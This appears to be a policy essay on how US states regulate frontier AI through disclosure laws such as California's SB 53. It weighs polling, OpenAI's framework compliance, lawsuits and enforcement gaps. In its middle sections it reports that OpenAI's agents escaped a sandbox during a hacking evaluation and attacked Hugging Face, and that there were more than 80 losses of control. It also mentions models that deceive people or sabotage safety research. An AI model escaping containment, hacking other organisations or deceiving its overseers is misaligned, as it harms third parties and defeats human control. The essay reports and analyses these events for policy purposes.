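Advocacy groups use polls to pressure individual members of Congress. In a survey of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 61 per cent of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member who voted to block state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). In June 2026, on the day Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Tech Oversight Project published polls from both sponsors' districts in *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). Trahan moved towards a federal floor five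 months later, but her constituents' views were only one of several pressures on her.

Survey evidence from officials is limited. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and drew answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Legislators from both parties cooperated readily at first, partly because nobody had yet linked AI to an existing partisan dispute. Agreement on "soft" measures later gave way to disputes over stronger ones.

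The frontier bills showed a similar pattern, with disclosure rules passing more easily than liability rules. But Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators before ChatGPT existed and studied laws on particular uses of AI. The few legislators who replied may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, but these officials do not vote on state frontier bills. It therefore remains unclear how state legislators and their staff weigh public opinion when they remove a duty from such a bill. Researchers could study this by giving randomly chosen legislators poll results from their own districts before a vote, then comparing their votes with those of their colleagues.

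### Would voters have chosen disclosure?

The polls give little sign that voters prefer transparency rules to stricter ones, a preference that might have explained why legislators dropped audits and liability. In Verasight's survey, compulsory disclosure and independent review each had 89 per cent support, with 55 per cent strongly in favour of disclosure and 53 per cent strongly in favour of review. A federal power to block a risky system had somewhat less support, at 80 per cent, with 45 per cent strongly in favour.

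Californians also supported the strictest parts of SB 1047 when asked about them separately. In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 1,000 voters in August 2024, 82 per cent backed the shutdown requirement and 80 per cent backed liability for catastrophic harm. Only 23 per cent wanted legislators to soften the bill, while 55 per cent wanted it left unchanged. The institute favoured the bill and wrote the arguments that accompanied those two options, so the true margin may have been smaller. Even so, if voters had preferred disclosure rules, more of them should have wanted a weaker bill.

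Public support for strict AI laws has limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults in a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov survey wanted to stop AI completely. In AIPI's June survey, voters preferred compulsory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. Frontier bills with audits or a shutdown duty are much less strict than such a ban.

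The main weakness of this evidence is that pollsters usually ask about one duty at a time, so people can approve of everything. A voter who had to choose between a disclosure law this year and a possible audit law later might well choose disclosure. But that choice depends on judging which laws can pass, which most voters have no reason to do.

The turn to disclosure therefore more likely came from legislators, governors and companies than from voters. Voters made it easier because they also like disclosure, and few of them probably know which duties an earlier draft contained.

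## What disclosure laws have produced in practice

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so it has the longest record of any American frontier AI law. The public can read developers' safety frameworks online, but the state has not yet published how many incidents developers have reported.

### What the state has released

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews them. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no reports as filed. Until the first report appears, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

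Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted in February 2026 that California's Office of Emergency Services had given out contact details but had not released its official reporting system. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but does not define "discover". Every three months, large developers also send the office a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

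Because much of the reporting is closed to the public, employees who speak up are an important check. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection.

The frameworks are public, but each large developer posts its framework on its own website, so there is no single place to see who has complied. OpenAI is the best-documented case because a watchdog group compared what the company had promised with what it published.

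### OpenAI's framework and the alleged breaches

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice covers the same four risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with the Code in mind too.

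The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then checked whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers to its new models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned none to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. The group alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

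OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. This account is hard to reconcile with a commitment to give every new model a tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their safety assessment results when they release a model, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A court might still find the older assessments sufficient.

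An earlier dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber risk. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the requirement in the safety report it released with the model, when the requirement first mattered.

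The Midas Project is an established critic of OpenAI, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group's founder in 2025. But anyone can repeat the group's check for missing tiers by reading the framework and the model reports. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed so far.

### The attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A developer that loses control of a model has to report the incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody died or was injured in this attack.

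KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as a further reason that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI might therefore have had to report any deception involved, but only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

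The public learned about the attack from the companies involved, not through SB 53. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed their models escaping containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. Outsiders cannot find out through SB 53, because it does not require developers to report every escape, and the reports it does require go to the state rather than the public.

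A wider definition would have been of limited help, because OpenAI did not detect the attack on its own. The state says the company learned of it from Hugging Face days later. A reporting duty does little if the developer doesn't monitor its own models closely enough to detect incidents.

OpenAI made much the same point in August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget called this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024", but that bill was SB 1047. The request is still notable because companies rarely ask for rules that would have covered their own worst incidents. OpenAI may have expected an amendment and preferred to help write it.

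Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing a narrower law over SB 1047. On September 4, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who had carried the New York and Illinois laws, in asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with outside verification. The three legislators evidently did not expect their state laws to be enough. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that advances in AI would probably "exceed the current speed of government action".

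### California sues under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but does not mention SB 53, the state's transparency law. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a business that breaks another statute can be liable under California's unfair competition law.

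California probably chose which law to sue under based on the remedy it wants. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for breaching its publication and reporting duties. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The suit has already produced information that the transparency law did not make public. Bonta's office alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret because a loss of control could be anything from a blocked attempt to reach the internet to an attack on another company. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, but the state points to a June intrusion into an Australian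 government health statistics portal.

Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account. That may not happen if the parties settle.

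Part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. General consumer law therefore already lets a state act on a developer's public promises. SB 53 also requires developers to make such promises, and to cover subjects they might prefer to leave out.

### Stronger powers in Europe

The European Commission can impose larger fines. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish summaries of their training data, using a template the Commission issued that July. The Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Shen and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's transparency provisions at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

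For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a European fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue. California could seek penalties for several violations, but it would need hundreds of them to reach $600 million.

The Commission has since sent information requests to developers. A request does not mean that a company has done anything wrong, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives misleading information. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, mostly waits for developers to report. Four months of European enforcement is too little to show whether the larger fines change what companies publish. The Commission may also want to build its first cases slowly because developers are likely to challenge them in court.

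### Can a state compel a developer to speak?

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training-data law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI relies partly on the Fifth Amendment, arguing that forced publication takes its property by making valuable secrets worthless. It also argues that AB 2013 compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, according to PPC Land.

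The trade-secrets argument depends on how much detail AB 2013 requires, which is unclear. LawAI notes that the law does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and that the Attorney General had issued no guidance and brought no enforcement action. A company could probably list broad types of data without revealing much to a competitor. SB 53 gives developers more protection because they can redact trade secrets from their frameworks.

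The free-speech argument matters more for frontier laws. American courts give legislatures more room to make a business disclose plain facts about its products than to make it express a view on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. Reporting that a model's weights were stolen looks like disclosing a fact, but describing how dangerous a model might become is closer to giving an opinion. xAI or another developer could argue that by requiring such a description, California is making it take part in a political debate.

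At least one case about a Californian AI transparency law has reached an appeals court, where the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, joined a brief defending the law. The case is probably xAI's, which concerns the disclosure of training data. A ruling on that would not settle whether a state can require a safety framework. California could argue that preventing mass casualties is a stronger reason for disclosure than informing people about datasets.

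If the courts did limit compulsory publication, legislators might end up passing stricter laws, such as audit requirements or limits on releases. These mainly regulate what a developer does, so they are less open to the same objection, although a duty to publish the auditor's report would raise it again.

### Three ways disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues, who include Ho, call the three gaps they found in training-data laws "disclosure fallacies".

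The **specification gap** is the difference between the information a law requires and the information its purpose calls for. AB 2013, for example, requires a company to disclose whether its datasets contain personal information, but not whose. SB 53 has a similar gap. It is meant to warn officials about catastrophic risk, but its definition of an incident left out the Hugging Face attack, the sort of event they needed to know about.

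The **enforcement gap** is the difference between what a law requires of companies and what anyone makes sure they do. Supporters of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues find the history of those labels discouraging. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48 per cent had labels that misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped making random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

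They recommend that a disclosure law name one responsible agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. AB 2013 does none of this. California would have to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. Breaking the law could be cheaper than complying, because a company that fully disclosed its training data might invite a much more expensive copyright suit. SB 53 does better because it makes the Attorney General responsible and has a higher penalty. But that penalty is still tiny for the largest developers, and officials need technical staff to judge whether a company has followed its plan for securing its models.

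The **impact gap** remains even if the information is relevant and accurate, because developers may carry on as before. OpenAI's conduct this year fits this quite well. The Midas Project publicised an alleged breach in February, and OpenAI then released three more models without the tiers it had promised. It announced stronger safeguards after its agents attacked another company. Public embarrassment over the hack seems to have had more effect than embarrassment over a document, although OpenAI may also have made smaller changes that nobody outside noticed.

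Stanford Law School's reviewers, who had given SB 53 low marks, similarly judged that the law fell short even on transparency, because nothing in it checks whether readers can understand what developers publish. They concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", and OpenAI's missing tiers are a good example.

### Judging a developer by its own plan

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described companies' obligations under SB 53 to Forlini: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." This gives companies a reason to choose vague rules. OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by promising tiers for four named risks. If it had promised only to "consider relevant risks", the Midas Project would have had nothing to check.

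A developer can also lower its standards over time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Competition is probably the main reason, but a law that turns promises into legal duties may also make companies more reluctant to retain promises that could prove expensive.

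Supporters of disclosure can answer that even a vague plan is useful evidence. Officials can compare frameworks, see which developers avoid specifics, and write a narrower rule that requires those specifics. Without SB 53, OpenAI might never have published a document that covered loss of control, and nobody could have shown that its later assessments left the subject out. The California Report made this argument before the law passed, and the argument has held up reasonably well for frameworks.

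Disclosure laws have worked poorly for incidents. The evidence that prompted calls for stricter rules in 2026 came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own statements and outside researchers. SB 53's incident reports may have contributed in private, but legislators won't get their first official summary until a year after the law took effect.

### First step or substitute?

If disclosure is a first step, places with transparency rules should adopt stricter duties sooner than places without them, but if it is a substitute for those duties, places with transparency rules should go no further than disclosure.

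| Jurisdiction | Transparency rule | Audits of frontier developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed September 2025 | Not compulsory under SB 53 |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Not compulsory |
| Illinois | None before July 2026 | Compulsory from 2028, adopted together with disclosure |
| Congress | None | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act |

California's 2026 laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, look like a next step, though neither bill required frontier developers to hire an auditor as introduced in 2025. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems and given participating developers some protection in court.

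If the final laws kept that design, they help create auditors but don't require developers to use them. A state register would still weaken the trade groups' argument that there are no certified auditors. But a certificate that protects a developer in court could also give companies and legislators a reason to treat voluntary checks as enough.

It is hard to credit SB 53 with either bill, because both began in early 2025, months before Newsom signed it and before developers had published anything under it. Experience with the law in 2026 might still have helped the bills pass.

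SB 1119 is a clearer example of a legislature adding audits, though for a different harm. The law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California had passed a lighter chatbot law, SB 243, the year before. Newsom signed SB 53 without its audit clause, but SB 1119 shows that he does not oppose all compulsory audits. He may have seen a stronger case for protecting children, or faced less resistance from frontier developers.

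The answer also depends on whether we look at one state or the whole country. In California and New York, disclosure laws have so far looked like a substitute for stricter rules, but Illinois built its audit law on the text of California's SB 53. SB 53 satisfied California's governor, but it may also have been a first step for other legislatures.

Two states are weak evidence of whether disclosure is a first step towards compulsory audits or a substitute for them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state with a transparency rule has a 30 per cent chance each year of adopting compulsory audits if disclosure is a first step, and a 2 per cent chance if it is a substitute. The chance that neither of two such states adopts them in a year is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, in the first case and 0.98 × 0.98, or 96 per cent, in the second. If neither does, someone who first thought the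 two explanations equally likely should now think a substitute about twice as likely as a first step. This calculation assumes that the two states decided independently, although Governor Hochul used California's law as her model.

The incidents of 2026 make even that estimate doubtful, because they raised the pressure for audits everywhere at once. A better test starts in January 2027, when California gets a new governor. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that third-party audits could return under Newsom's successor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If the legislature passes an audit requirement and the new governor signs it, Newsom's reluctance will look like a better explanation for the delay than SB 53. If the requirement fails again, with SB 53 as the stated reason, the case that SB 53 became a substitute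 for audits will be much stronger.
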